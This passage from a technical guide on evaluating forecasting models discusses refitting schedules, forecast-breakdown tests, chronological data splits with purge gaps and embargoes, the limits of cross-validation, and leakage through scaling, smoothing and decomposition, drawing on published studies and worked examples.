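Refitting on an expanding window barely helps. After 100 new observations, the estimated slope has moved only from 0.8 to about 0.73. The window still holds 200 older observations, which have more influence on the least-squares fit because the series varied more widely under the steeper slope. The rolling window reaches the new slope once its last old observation drops out. Its noisier estimates add a little error in the stable period, but it makes up for this within about 30 steps of the shift. Over the whole test, the average extra error is about 10% for fixed weights, 8% for the expanding window and 4% for the rolling window.

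If the slope fell only to 0.75, the frozen model would be more accurate than the rolling window, with about 1.4% extra error compared with 2%. Refitting on a short window improves accuracy only when the true weights have changed by more than the estimation noise that refitting adds.

### What studies of refitting schedules found

Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, compared schedules for updating conventional models that forecast each series separately, mainly exponential smoothing, on two large collections of monthly and daily series. The schedules ranged from never updating the model to selecting its form and estimating its parameters again at every review, the date on which a business revises its forecasts. Intermediate schedules, such as re-estimating certain parameters without selecting the form again, were at least as accurate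 as full updating and took much less computation. Spiliotis and Petropoulos reached similar conclusions for popular machine-learning methods.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, asked the same question about global models, which learn one set of weights from many series at once. The study covers ten of them: linear regression, four methods based on decision trees, and five neural networks. It uses 28,298 series of daily Walmart product sales from the M5 dataset and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers in the VN1 dataset. Two of the models, a random forest and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), ran only on VN1 because they require a lot of computation.

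Zanotti tested forecasts over one year, moving the forecast origin forward one step at a time. Zanotti refitted on an expanding window at intervals from 7 to 364 days on M5 and from 1 to 52 weeks on VN1. The longest interval on each dataset means no refitting. The table shows the shortest and longest intervals on M5. The point error is the root mean squared error divided by that of a naive forecast on the training data. The probabilistic error scores a set of forecast quantiles, which describe the range of likely outcomes. Lower is better for both.

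| Model | Point error, weekly refits | Point error, no refits | Probabilistic error, weekly refits | Probabilistic error, no refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.268 | 0.274 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 0.738 | 0.736 | 0.245 | 0.254 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.247 | 0.252 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.282 | 0.272 |
| MLP (network) | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.263 | 0.277 |
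| TCN (network) | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.272 | 0.284 |
| NBEATSx (network) | 0.798 | 0.797 | 0.262 | 0.276 |
| NHITS (network) | 0.811 | 0.807 | 0.267 | 0.279 |

Zanotti reports that point accuracy falls by less than 5% without refitting, a pattern that is stable for every model except CatBoost. On M5, seven of the eight models were equally or slightly more accurate with year-old weights. CatBoost lost about 1%, and its errors varied irregularly from one refitting schedule to the next. Probabilistic accuracy fell by 2% to 5% for every model except CatBoost.

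Some of the variation between refit schedules is probably training noise. NHITS had a point error of 0.818 when refit every 21 days, but 0.809 when refit every 14 or 30 days. This 0.009 difference is larger than the difference between refitting weekly and never refitting.

The VN1 results are harder to interpret. NBEATSx and NHITS forecast about 15% more accurately without refitting than with weekly refits, which may be due more to unstable training on short series than to any advantage of old weights. The LSTM and the TCN both had a point error of 1.960 under all ten schedules. They probably learned almost nothing and issued nearly identical forecasts that hardly responded to the data, which would leave them little accuracy to lose as their weights aged. Their probabilistic errors, however, rose by more than 12% without refitting, well above the 5% to 6% that Zanotti gives as typical.

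Without refitting, XGBoost's computing time on M5 fell by 92%, from 15,417 to 1,160 seconds. For NHITS it fell by only 49%, probably because the network still had to produce new forecasts from every origin. Refitting takes more computation when a forecaster averages several models, because each one needs new weights. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) also reports that refitting less often saves a great deal of computation with minimal loss of accuracy, particularly for point forecasts.

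These results apply less directly to one-step forecasts. Zanotti's horizons were 28 days on M5 and 13 weeks on VN1, and the score averages over all steps up to the horizon. This averaging can understate how much error old weights add to one-step forecasts. In the AR(1) example, keeping the slope at 0.8 after the true slope has dropped to 0.4 raises the one-step mean squared error by 19%. Averaged over horizons of 1 to 28 steps, the increase is only about 4%, because after a dozen steps both slopes give forecasts close to the long-run mean. With an outdated trend, averaging would instead overstate the added one-step error, since the trend's error accumulates with every step. Zanotti also assumed a stable data-generating process and did not test series with strong drift.

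### Refitting and the stability of forecasts

A planner who has ordered stock for 1 December may have to change the order if the forecast for that date changes. Vertical stability is the consistency of successive forecasts for the same date. Zanotti's follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measures vertical stability under the same refitting schedules and adds 2,557 daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, covering finance, industry and other fields.

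Point forecasts generally became steadier as refitting became rarer, and point accuracy again hardly changed. Each refit produces a somewhat different model, so forecasts can move even when the new data contain little new information. Stability alone is a weak reason to prefer a model, however, because a model that always predicts the same number is perfectly stable. Stability also has no direct meaning when forecasts are only one step ahead, because each date receives a single forecast, with no earlier one to compare it with.

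Unlike the global models in the study, exponential smoothing fitted to each M5 series separately lost accuracy steadily as the interval between refits grew, for both point and probabilistic forecasts. The study's explanation is that a global model learns patterns shared by thousands of series, so a change in any one series matters less. A model fitted to one series lacks those shared patterns. A refitting schedule that worked for global models may therefore not suit a separate small model for each series.

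### Mixed schedules and fair comparisons

Many tests fall between fixed weights and refitting at every step. In *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski forecast the volatility, or size of price swings, of eleven US stocks. They divide the test period into five blocks and refit each model before each block. Within a block, the inputs update daily and the weights stay fixed. They choose the training settings, such as tree depth, only once, on the first 252 observations.

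The blocks are long. For Apple, the first one-day-ahead block covers 1,034 trading days, from June 2002 to July 2006, with weights fitted on only 316 observations. One of the models is a linear regression on past volatility and trading volume. In its 22-day-ahead version for Johnson & Johnson, the coefficients on past volatility sum to 0.61 in the first block and to between 0.98 and 0.99 in the other four. A sum near 1 means the forecast carries recent volatility forward almost in full. The small first sample evidently gave poor weights, and the model kept them for the whole block.

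These weights affect the comparison with the naive forecast, which has no weights to become outdated. The naive forecast's average loss was 33% lower than the regression's at 22 days, but only 2% lower at one day. Three stocks, including Johnson & Johnson and Apple, account for nearly all of the 22-day gap, and the regression did better on six of the eleven stocks at that horizon. Lis and colleagues say that their conclusions depend on the infrequent refits and on choosing settings only once. A regression of this size takes very little time to fit, so a run with more frequent refits would show how much of the gap comes from the schedule.

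Models in the same test can also be refitted on different schedules. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) forecasts monthly Canadian inflation from September 2020 to April 2026. It refits the tree models every month and the recurrent networks every three months, because training networks repeatedly takes a lot of computation. The one-month RMSEs, in percentage points of inflation, were as follows.

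| Model | Refitting schedule | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, a linear model of monthly changes | Every month | 0.486 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | Every three months | 0.648 |
| XGBoost (trees) | Every month | 0.920 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | Every three months | 0.964 |
| Random forest (trees) | Every month | 1.123 |

Such a comparison is fair between complete systems, provided each model runs on the schedule it would have in practice. As a comparison of model types, it mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the schedule. Running the trees on the three-month schedule as well would separate the two and take very little computation. Here the GRU beat both tree models despite having older weights, so the schedule cannot explain that result. It could explain part of the GRU's gap to ARIMA.

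### Testing for a forecast breakdown

A fixed-weight run can also help to establish whether a model has stopped working as well as it did in training. Econometricians call a lasting deterioration a forecast breakdown. The test by Giacomini and Rossi from 2009, as Perron and Yamamoto (2018) describe it in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, compares losses in the test period with losses in training. A loss here is usually the squared error. Each test forecast has a surprise loss, which is its own loss minus the average training loss:

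$$SL_t = L_t - \bar{L}_{\text{train}}$$

The test adds up the surprise losses and divides the sum by an estimate of its standard error. A large positive value is evidence of a breakdown. Even if the series hasn't changed, a model usually does somewhat worse on new data because it has fitted some noise in its training data. The tester can subtract a correction for this overfitting.

Perron and Yamamoto recommend the fixed scheme for all such tests, although they note that rolling or expanding windows usually forecast better when a series is unstable. Refitting makes a change harder to detect because the new weights adapt to it and bring the losses back down. In the AR(1) example, the average extra error over the 100 steps after the shift is about 20% with fixed weights, 16% with an expanding window and 6% with a rolling one. Even with fixed weights, the rise in mean squared error is about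 0.2 and, with normally distributed noise, its standard error is also about 0.2, so the test would usually miss a halving of the slope in a sample this short.

The original test also assumes that any break happens exactly where training ends. In the AR(1) example the break comes 100 steps later, so the stable first half of the test period dilutes the average. Perron and Yamamoto propose several alternatives, including the double sup-Wald test. For each of a range of training end dates, this test finds the date at which the average test loss changes most, and it keeps the strongest result. It also works better when there are two breaks, which can partly cancel out in a simple before-and-after comparison. In their simulations, it was one of only two tests whose power, the chance of detecting a real change, kept rising with the size of the change for every kind of series they considered.

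A breakdown is not always a reason to refit, because, as Perron and Yamamoto stress, losses also rise when the random shocks become larger, even if the weights are still correct. The US inflation model in the previous section had a test error about one and a half times its typical training error, which could come from either an outdated slope or more turbulent quarters. Running the frozen model and a refitted one over the same origins can help identify the cause. If the errors of both rise by the same amount, larger shocks are more likely. If only the frozen model gets worse, its weights are probably out of date. These tests use a completed run, and monitoring a live model raises further problems.

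### Series with strong drift

Refitting should matter most when the relationship between past and future values changes substantially. Some evidence comes from exchange rates, where Rossi and Inoue report that model instability is widespread. They suggest this may explain why several economic models beat the naive forecast only when fitted on short windows.

In a more recent case, Canadian inflation after 2020 rose from near zero to 8.1% in 2022, then fell back towards the central bank's 2% target. Agyekum reports the one-month forecast errors separately for the surge, from January 2021 to June 2023, and for the decline that followed.

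| Model | RMSE, inflation surge | RMSE, disinflation |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.584 | 0.360 |
| GRU | 0.818 | 0.389 |
| XGBoost | 1.177 | 0.530 |
| LSTM | 1.228 | 0.570 |
| Random forest | 1.483 | 0.493 |

Monthly refitting did not keep the tree models accurate during the surge. Like the regression tree in the bakery example, a random forest cannot forecast above the highest value in its training data, so each refit could raise that limit only to a level inflation had already reached. Every leaf in Agyekum's forest also averages at least three past months, most of them from the earlier period of low inflation. ARIMA forecasts the change from the latest observed value, so its forecasts picked up the higher level through its inputs as soon as each figure was published. The difference between these two models during the surge probably came more from their form than from their weights.

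Agyekum's results do not show how much refitting contributed, because the study has no frozen version of any model. Zanotti's results do not show this either, because they include frozen models but no series chosen for strong drift. A direct test would run the same model frozen, refitted on an expanding window and refitted on a rolling window, all through one large shift. If the model forecasts levels, it would help to include a version that forecasts changes, which may recover more accuracy than any refitting schedule.

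## Splitting the data into training, validation and test periods

Before the evaluation loop starts, the tester must divide the data into a training period for fitting the weights, a validation period for choosing the model's settings, and a test period left untouched until the final measurement. The rules for doing this are simple for one-step forecasts, but less obvious when an outcome takes several days to complete or when a model trains on data from both before and after the test period.

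### One split in full

Suppose a series has 2,000 daily values and a model reads the last 64 to forecast the next one. A sample is one input window and its target, the value the model should predict. The first possible target is day 65, because earlier days have fewer than 64 days before them.

| Period | Target days | Number of targets | Days that supply the inputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
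| Training | 65–1400 | 1,336 | 1–1399 | Fit the weights |
| Validation | 1401–1700 | 300 | 1337–1699 | Choose settings, stop training |
| Test | 1701–2000 | 300 | 1637–1999 | Measure the finished model |

The input window for day 1401 covers days 1337 to 1400, all of which belong to the training period. This is not leakage, because the forecast origin is day 1400 and a live forecaster would have had all 64 values that evening. The weights were also fitted to these values, but any model in live use takes recent history as input and may have been trained on it.

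Targets can't cross the boundary in the same way. If day 1401 were a training target, the fitting procedure would adjust the weights to reduce the error on that day. The validation error for that day would then be a training residual, which is weak evidence of how accurate the model is on new data.

Some testers cut the series into three pieces first and then build the windows inside each piece. This is safe, but the first validation target becomes day 1465, so the validation period loses 64 of its 300 targets and the test period loses another 64. The lost days are the ones in each period that are closest to the training data.

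If day 1 is 1 January, the test period runs from late August to late June, so it would not show an ice-cream seller how accurate the forecasts are in July. Validation and test periods of 365 days each would cover every season but leave 130 fewer training targets.

### Outcomes that take several days

A one-step target is complete one day after its forecast origin. Many models predict an outcome over several days, such as total sales over the next five days, and that outcome can include days from two of the periods.

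The general rule is to assign each sample to the period in which its outcome becomes known. *Calibration Bets on the Past* (Ye, 2026), a study of quantization (storing a trained network's numbers in fewer bits), applies this rule to volatility forecasts for S&P 500 stocks. The target is the standard deviation of a stock's returns over the next five trading days, so each sample belongs to the period that contains the fifth day. The 64-day input windows may reach back across a boundary, as in the split above.

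This keeps later returns out of earlier periods, so no training target contains a validation return. Ye also claims that every return in a validation or test target lies inside that target's own period, but that doesn't follow. A five-day outcome that ends on the first trading day of the test year contains one return from that year and four from the year before. Likewise, the first validation target contains four returns from the training period, and the last training targets contain them too.

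A second condition closes the gap. Let $E$ be the last day whose data training may use, and let a sample with origin $t$ have an outcome that covers days $t+1$ to $t+h$. Then

$$\text{training: } t + h \le E, \qquad \text{evaluation: } t \ge E.$$

The tester drops the origins from $E-h+1$ to $E-1$ because they satisfy neither condition. These $h-1$ origins form the purge gap, which is empty for one-step targets. For five-day targets with $E = 1400$, the last training origin is day 1395, the first validation origin is day 1400, and the tester drops the four origins from 1396 to 1399. The same gap applies between validation and test.

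The gap is still $h-1$ when the target is a single value $h$ days ahead. A forecast of day 1401 made on day 1396 shares no outcome with the training targets, but weights fitted on data up to day 1400 use four days of data that were not available on day 1396.

In Ye's case the omission affects about four of roughly 250 dates a year, and the network trains on neither the validation year nor the test year, so the results would hardly change. With monthly data and a 12-month target, the same mistake would contaminate 11 of the first 12 evaluation outcomes.

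Software sometimes uses a gap of $h$ instead. For example, *Financial Cross-Validation*, a guide to the Python library temporalcv, sets a gap of 5 for five-day returns. One possible reason is that a five-day return is calculated from six prices, so two adjacent targets can share a price without sharing a daily return. The shared price is already known at the later forecast's origin, so dropping the extra sample is unnecessary, but it loses very little data.

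### The embargo

In finance, the purge gap usually appears with an embargo. In *The 7 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, López de Prado (2017) proposes both as fixes for k-fold cross-validation, where most test folds have training data on both sides.

The problem arises when inputs change slowly and targets overlap. Two five-day returns that start one day apart share four daily returns, so their correlation is about 0.8 even if daily returns are pure noise. If the input is also nearly the same on both days, a model trained on one day will tend to predict the other correctly, even when the input has no predictive value.

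Purging removes every training observation whose label overlaps a test label in time. The embargo then removes some training observations immediately after the test fold, because their inputs still resemble those in the fold. López de Prado suggests an embargo of about 1% of all observations.

Suppose the 2,000 days form five folds, and the third fold holds the five-day labels that start on days 801 to 1200. Its last label runs to day 1204. Purging drops the training labels that start on days 797 to 800 and on days 1201 to 1204. A 20-day embargo also drops those that start on days 1205 to 1224. Together, purging and the embargo remove 28 of about 1,600 training labels.

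López de Prado points out that training data before the test period need no embargo, because labels that end before the test begins contain only information already available by then. A purely chronological split therefore needs a purge gap but no embargo, since no training data come after the test. Some walk-forward studies still report an embargo, but the term there usually just means a wider gap.

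The 1% figure is a rule of thumb that doesn't depend on the length of the model's input window. With a 64-day window, training samples up to 64 days after a test fold still contain test values among their inputs. A study of temperature forecasts, discussed below, examines whether this does any harm.

### How validation data get used up

The validation period serves up to three purposes, and each one makes its error a less reliable guide to new data.

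The first use of the validation period is early stopping. A neural network trains in repeated passes over the training data, and too many passes make it fit noise. After each pass, the training program measures the validation error. It stops when that error has not improved for a set number of passes, called the patience, and restores the weights that had the lowest error. Ye uses a patience of 20 and allows up to 300 passes, so a single training run may compare hundreds of versions of the same network on the same validation year.

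Tuning, the choice of settings such as network size, adds more comparisons. For each of six network designs, Ye tries five sizes and three dropout rates (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting). With three random starts per combination, that makes 45 training runs per design and 270 in total. Choosing between designs by validation error would be a third round of selection.

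When many settings are compared, the lowest measured error is usually low partly through luck. Suppose 15 settings have the same true RMSE, and chance moves each measured value independently by about 1%. The best of the 15 will look about 1.7% better than it really is, and the best of 100 about 2.5% better. Errors measured on the same days tend to move together, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (Lopez de Prado, 2018) likewise argues that cross-validation contributes to overfitting when researchers use it to tune.

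So researchers should not report the chosen model's validation error as its expected error. The test error is a fair estimate, provided that nobody has used test results to choose a model. If validation data are plentiful, one option is to use days 1401 to 1550 for early stopping and days 1551 to 1700 for comparing settings. This makes each comparison noisier, but the settings are no longer compared on the data used for early stopping.

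Ye tunes the settings once, training on 2009 to 2015 and validating on 2016, and uses them for all eight test years from 2018 to 2025, so no test year can influence them. The drawback is that the settings are nine years old by 2025, and later data might have led to a better choice.

### Whether to retrain on the validation data

Once the settings are final, the tester can keep the weights fitted on days 65 to 1400 or refit them on days 65 to 1700. Both choices are fair because neither uses a test target.

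Retraining lowers the average age of the weights during the test from about 450 days to about 150, because without it the weights are 300 days old when the test starts. It also reduces estimation error by enlarging the sample. A linear regression on all 64 past values has 64 slopes to estimate, and the noise in those estimates raises the mean squared error by roughly $64/n$ of its unavoidable part, where $n$ is the number of training targets. The increase is 4.8% with 1,336 targets and 3.9% with 1,636.

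Retraining on the training and validation data together leaves no validation period for early stopping. The usual solution is to base the number of passes on the earlier run. If the network stopped after 40 passes over 1,336 samples, then 33 passes over 1,636 samples give about the same number of weight updates. But no validation data remains to check the retrained network, so a bad training run will show up only in the test.

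Retraining suits models with a stable fitting procedure, such as regressions and most tree models, better than networks whose results vary between random starts. For a network, averaging several retrained copies reduces this variation. Ye doesn't retrain, so the weights for each test year come from data that end a full year before that year.

The choice should match live use, and the tester has to make it before seeing any test errors. Running both versions and reporting the better one would turn the test period into a second validation period.

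### Nested walk-forward designs

A single test of 300 days covers one stretch of history. A nested walk-forward design repeats tuning, fitting and testing at several dates. The inner loop chooses the settings using only data from before the test block, and the outer loop measures the result and moves forward.

On the 2,000 days, three rounds could look like this, with one-step targets throughout.

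| Round | Training targets | Validation targets | Test targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65–1200 | 1201–1400 | 1401–1600 |
| 2 | 65–1400 | 1401–1600 | 1601–1800 |
| 3 | 65–1600 | 1601–1800 | 1801–2000 |

Days 1401 to 1600 are the test block in round 1 and the validation block in round 2. This reuse is fair because every forecast in round 2's test block has its origin on day 1600 or later. The design gives 600 test forecasts instead of 300, but it requires three rounds of tuning, or 135 training runs at 45 per round.

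The weights stay fixed within each block but change between blocks, and the settings may change too. As with refitting, the final score therefore describes a procedure rather than a single frozen model.

The rules of a walk-forward test have to stay the same throughout. Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, ensures this by committing to the analysis plan in advance and forbidding any use of the test data before the final measurement. The plan separates forecast estimation, model selection and performance measurement.

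Ye's scheme falls between the single split and the fully nested design. It moves forward a year at a time and repeats the early stopping but not the tuning. Tuning accounts for most of the computation in nesting, so not repeating it is sensible when the best settings are unlikely to change much.

### Whether windows built before the split leak

If a tester builds every input window on the full series and then divides the one-step samples by target date, the result is the same chronological split as at the start of this section. Test inputs reach back into the training period, but no training sample contains a value from after that period. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* warns against building the windows before splitting the data, which is too broad a warning for chronological splits.

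The study tests the warning on 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017, using an LSTM that takes ten days of input in its main configuration. The arm that the study calls leaky builds the windows before the split. The clean arm splits the data first, then builds windows separately within each partition. The comparison covers an 80/20 split into training and test data, a 70/10/20 split with a validation period, and ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives the average RMSE in degrees over repeated runs, and the lag is the number of days ahead.

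| Design | Lag | Split first ("clean") | Windows first ("leaky") | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 1 | 1.6596 | 1.6569 | 0.2% |
| 80/20 | 2 | 1.7533 | 1.7964 | −2.5% |
| 80/20 | 3 | 2.0325 | 1.9804 | 2.6% |
| 70/10/20 | 1 | 1.6848 | 1.6522 | 1.9% |
| 70/10/20 | 2 | 1.8800 | 1.8492 | 1.6% |
| 70/10/20 | 3 | 2.6100 | 2.4802 | 5.0% |
| Ten-fold | 1 | 1.9359 | 1.8646 | 3.7% |
| Ten-fold | 2 | 2.0868 | 1.6841 | 19.3% |
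| Ten-fold | 3 | 2.8925 | 2.2987 | 20.5% |

The study concludes that ten-fold cross-validation is highly vulnerable to leakage and that chronological splits are robust. The gap in the chronological splits stays below 5%, even in further runs with shorter windows. There is nothing to leak at lag 1 in these splits, so the small differences there must come from random variation or the different sets of targets.

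The ten-fold result is harder to accept as a measure of leakage, because the two arms differ in more than that.

Both arms split the data into ten contiguous folds, and for every fold except the last, the training data include days after that fold. So only the last fold of the clean arm is strictly chronological, although the study describes the whole arm that way.

The arms are also evaluated on different targets. With a ten-day window and a lag of 3, the first 12 days of a fold can't be targets in the clean arm, which removes about 8% of the fold's roughly 146 days.

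The training windows differ too. Removing a fold from the middle of the series leaves two pieces of training data. If the clean arm joined them before building windows, 12 windows would span the gap of almost five months. In a series with strong seasons, the inputs and targets in those windows could differ by well over ten degrees. The study doesn't report how it handled the gap.

The supposed leak is small. In the arm that builds windows before splitting the data, about 12 of roughly 1,300 training windows contain values from the test fold, and only as inputs, never as targets. It is hard to see how this could cut an LSTM's error by a fifth.

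Random variation explains part of the pattern. The study didn't fix its random seeds, and at lag 2 the standard deviation between runs was 0.47 in the clean arm, against 0.012 in the other arm. A few bad runs could have produced most of the 19% gap at that lag, but not the gap at lag 3, where the clean arm's results varied little between runs. In the arm with windows first, the ten-fold cross-validation error is also lower at lag 2 than at lag 1, although forecasting two days ahead should be harder.

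The study also doesn't state which data it used for early stopping in the 80/20 split, which has no validation period. If it used the test data, the test scores for that split are too good. That might help explain why the 80/20 split has a much lower error than the 70/10/20 split at lag 3, even though both test on the last 20% of the series.

A better test would score the same targets in both arms, build no windows across holes and remove only the training windows that contain test values. Until someone runs that test, the 20.5% is a measure of how much pipeline details can change a score. The study's advice to use chronological splits is still sound. It also advises building windows only after splitting, but this discards usable targets and, for one-step forecasts, doesn't prevent any leak.

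### When ordinary cross-validation is defensible

The case for ordinary cross-validation on time series depends on an exception for pure autoregressions with uncorrelated errors. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) support this exception with theory and simulations in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*.

In an autoregression, each sample holds a few past values and the value that follows them. If the model includes the true relationship, perhaps along with some unnecessary lags, then what remains after the prediction is new noise, unrelated to the noise in any other sample. Training on samples from before and after the held-out one therefore gives no information about its noise, and the held-out error is about as large as the error on new data would be. At least for these models, it does no harm if a test value also appears as an input in other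 samples.

The argument fails if the errors are correlated, which software can check. *CVar*, by Caceres and Hyndman, documents a cross-validation function in R's forecast package that applies a Ljung-Box test for correlation between residuals up to a chosen number of steps apart (24 by default). If the test finds correlation, the user should discard the cross-validated errors, according to Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*.

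If the test detects no correlation in the residuals, that is weaker evidence of its absence in short series, where cross-validation is most useful. With 100 residuals, a correlation of 0.1 is only one standard error from zero and will usually go undetected.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, examined how cross-validation performs on real data, where the assumption of an unchanging process often fails. They took 62 series, including water consumption, air quality, share prices and river flows, and set aside the last 30% of each. They used eleven methods to estimate the model's future error from the first 70%, then retrained the model on that whole 70% and scored its next-value forecasts on the rest to get the true error. This true error is essentially a one-step walk-forward error with fixed weights.

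Ordinary cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 series that a statistical test classed as stationary (constant mean, variance and correlation structure), but it was among the worst methods on the 31 non-stationary series. Repeated holdout was the best method overall. It picks ten random cut points, trains on a stretch before each one and tests on the stretch after it. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the methods that preserve time order tended to overestimate it, which is less dangerous for someone about to rely on a forecast.

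Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in this comparison did nothing explicit about non-stationarity, so poor estimates might reflect poor models. The objection is only partly fair, because Cerqueira and colleagues list about half of the series as differenced to remove a trend. The remaining non-stationarity was probably change in the variance or the correlations, which differencing doesn't remove. Hewamalage and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that the remedy depends on the kind of change. A predictable trend or seasonal pattern can be removed first, and cross-validation then works on the remainder. After a gradual change, a validation period at the end of the series is the best guide. No method works for a sudden break that lies entirely in the future.

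Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, simulates autoregressive series whose coefficients drift slowly. With no drift, cross-validation gave the most accurate error estimates. As the drift grew, its estimates deteriorated faster than those of the time-ordered schemes, and it often had the largest bias and variance even when the drift was fairly small. On daily data for S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015, randomised cross-validation did worst, and the difference from the time-ordered schemes was about 10% of the error estimate.

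Schnaubelt explains that schemes that preserve time order train on less data, which makes the model look worse than it will be, while schemes that ignore time order miss the loss of accuracy from drift, which makes it look better. Under very strong drift, a single validation block at the end became preferable in terms of variance, presumably because older data was of little use for predicting the future.

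In a fixed-weight evaluation, cross-validation is best used on the data that precede the test. A forecaster with 150 monthly values might use cross-validation on the first 120 to choose the number of lags, fit the chosen model once on all 120, and then run the walk-forward test on the last 30. Cross-validation can't replace the walk-forward test, because its score averages several models trained on different subsets, none of which is the model that will be used.

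## Leakage through features, preprocessing and data timing

A chronological split keeps later targets out of the training data, but later information can still reach a forecast through its inputs. To prevent this, every number that goes into the forecast for day $t+1$ must be computable at the forecast origin, day $t$. This includes raw values, features (quantities computed from raw values, such as a weekly average), scaling constants and any values that fill gaps.

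In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) include the same rule in their definition of a forecasting task. They distinguish feature leakage, in which the inputs contain later information, from parametric leakage, in which the model's training data already contained the outcomes. Correcting the inputs does not remove parametric leakage, because it is in the model's weights.

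Some facts about the future satisfy the rule. For example, a bakery can use tomorrow's weekday, a public holiday, or a planned price cut, because it already knows them tonight.

### Scaling

Neural networks train more reliably on numbers of moderate size, so testers usually subtract a mean from each value and divide by a standard deviation. If they compute both from the whole series, every scaled input depends on the test period.

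The bakery in the earlier example sold 20 to 24 loaves a day on its six training days and 29 to 32 on its four test days. The mean is 22.2 over the training days and 25.5 over all ten. Day 6, with 23 loaves, is 0.6 standard deviations above average on the training scale and 0.6 below average on the whole-series scale. A model that halves the gap from the average each day forecasts 22.6 loaves for day 7 on the training scale and 24.25 on the whole-series scale. The bakery sold 30 that day, so the leak from the test days made the forecast more accurate.

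The size of this leak depends on the model. An ordinary regression with an intercept gives the same forecasts under either scaling, because its coefficients adjust to cancel the constants. A plain regression tree also gives the same forecasts. The forecasts change for models without an intercept and for neural networks, whose weights start small and so keep early forecasts close to the scaling mean.

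Scaling to a range from 0 to 1 can leak more. Some networks end in a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. If the bakery data are scaled with the training minimum and maximum, such a network can never forecast more than 24 loaves. Scaling with the minimum and maximum of the whole series raises that limit to 32, the highest value in the test period.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, lists normalising data before the split as a common cause of optimistic scores. Reusing the normalisation constants from training, as the evaluation loop already requires, avoids this problem.

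Another option is to scale each input window with its own mean and standard deviation. This follows the rule and handles a change of level better. At the origin of day 9, the last three sales figures are 30, 31 and 29, which are 5 to 7 standard deviations above average on the training scale but close to average on the window's own scale. However, the scaled inputs no longer show whether sales are high or low by historical standards, unless the tester supplies the level as a separate input.

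Window scaling can also leak the target if the code includes it in the window. For example, with days 4 to 6 (23, 24 and 23 loaves) as inputs and day 7 (30 loaves) as the target, scaling all four values from 0 to 1 turns the inputs into 0, 0.14 and 0. No input equals 1, so the target must be the maximum, and a model can learn to use this.

### Smoothing and gap-filling with later values

A centred moving average replaces each value with the average of its neighbours on both sides. The three-day version is

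$$m_t = \frac{y_{t-1} + y_t + y_{t+1}}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y_{t+1} = 3m_t - y_t - y_{t-1}.$$

A linear regression that receives $m_t$ and the last two observations can learn the weights 3, −1 and −1 and forecast without error. For day 6 of the bakery series, $m_t$ is 25.67, and $3 \times 25.67 - 23 - 24 = 30$. The leak is less obvious with a longer centred average, but the difference between two successive averages still reveals the next value. A trailing average, which covers only the latest days up to $t$, is safe. It reacts late to changes, but a live forecaster would have the same delay.

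Smoothing the target inflates the score even if the inputs are free of leakage. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, found this practice in published share price forecasts, where researchers remove noise from the series with a wavelet filter and then measure errors against the filtered series.

A random walk shows how large the effect can be. If a price moves each day by an unpredictable step with standard deviation 1, the naive forecast is the best possible and has an RMSE of 1. If a three-day centred average replaces the target, the RMSE of the same naive forecast drops to 0.75, even though the price is no more predictable. If the inputs are smoothed in the same way, forecasting that the smoothed series will repeat two-thirds of its latest change gives an RMSE of 0.43.

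According to Sitaula and Opitz, a forecast no better than the naive one can appear to cut the error by 30–40% when a study uses smoothed targets, leaves out the naive forecast and reports only the best of several training runs. They also say that each practice alone can shift the RMSE by a factor of ten, which is hard to reconcile with the 30–40% figure.

Filling gaps by interpolation uses later values too. Suppose the bakery loses its sales figure for day 6. A straight line between day 5 (24 loaves) and day 7 (30 loaves) gives 27, and a model that continues the line from 24 to 27 forecasts exactly 30 for day 7. Carrying the day 5 figure forward would fill the gap with 24 without using day 7. The same problem arises when a tester turns monthly data into weekly data by interpolation. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) avoids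 it by repeating the interpolation at each origin with only the observations up to that month.

### Decomposing the whole series before the split

Decomposition separates a series into simpler components, such as a slow trend, a seasonal cycle and faster fluctuations. In a common design, one model forecasts each component and the forecasts are added together. Many published studies decompose the whole series before splitting it.

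Empirical mode decomposition (EMD) can leak future values into a forecast's inputs. The algorithm finds the peaks and troughs of the series, draws one smooth curve through the peaks and another through the troughs, and subtracts the average of the two curves. Several rounds of this leave the fastest component, which the algorithm subtracts from the series before repeating the procedure on the remainder. Between two peaks, the upper curve depends on both, so a component's value today depends on the next peak, which hasn't happened yet.

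Wavelet methods leak because they take weighted averages over time that include future values. The tourism study proves that the filters of the empirical wavelet transform are symmetric, so a value three months ahead has the same weight as a value three months back.

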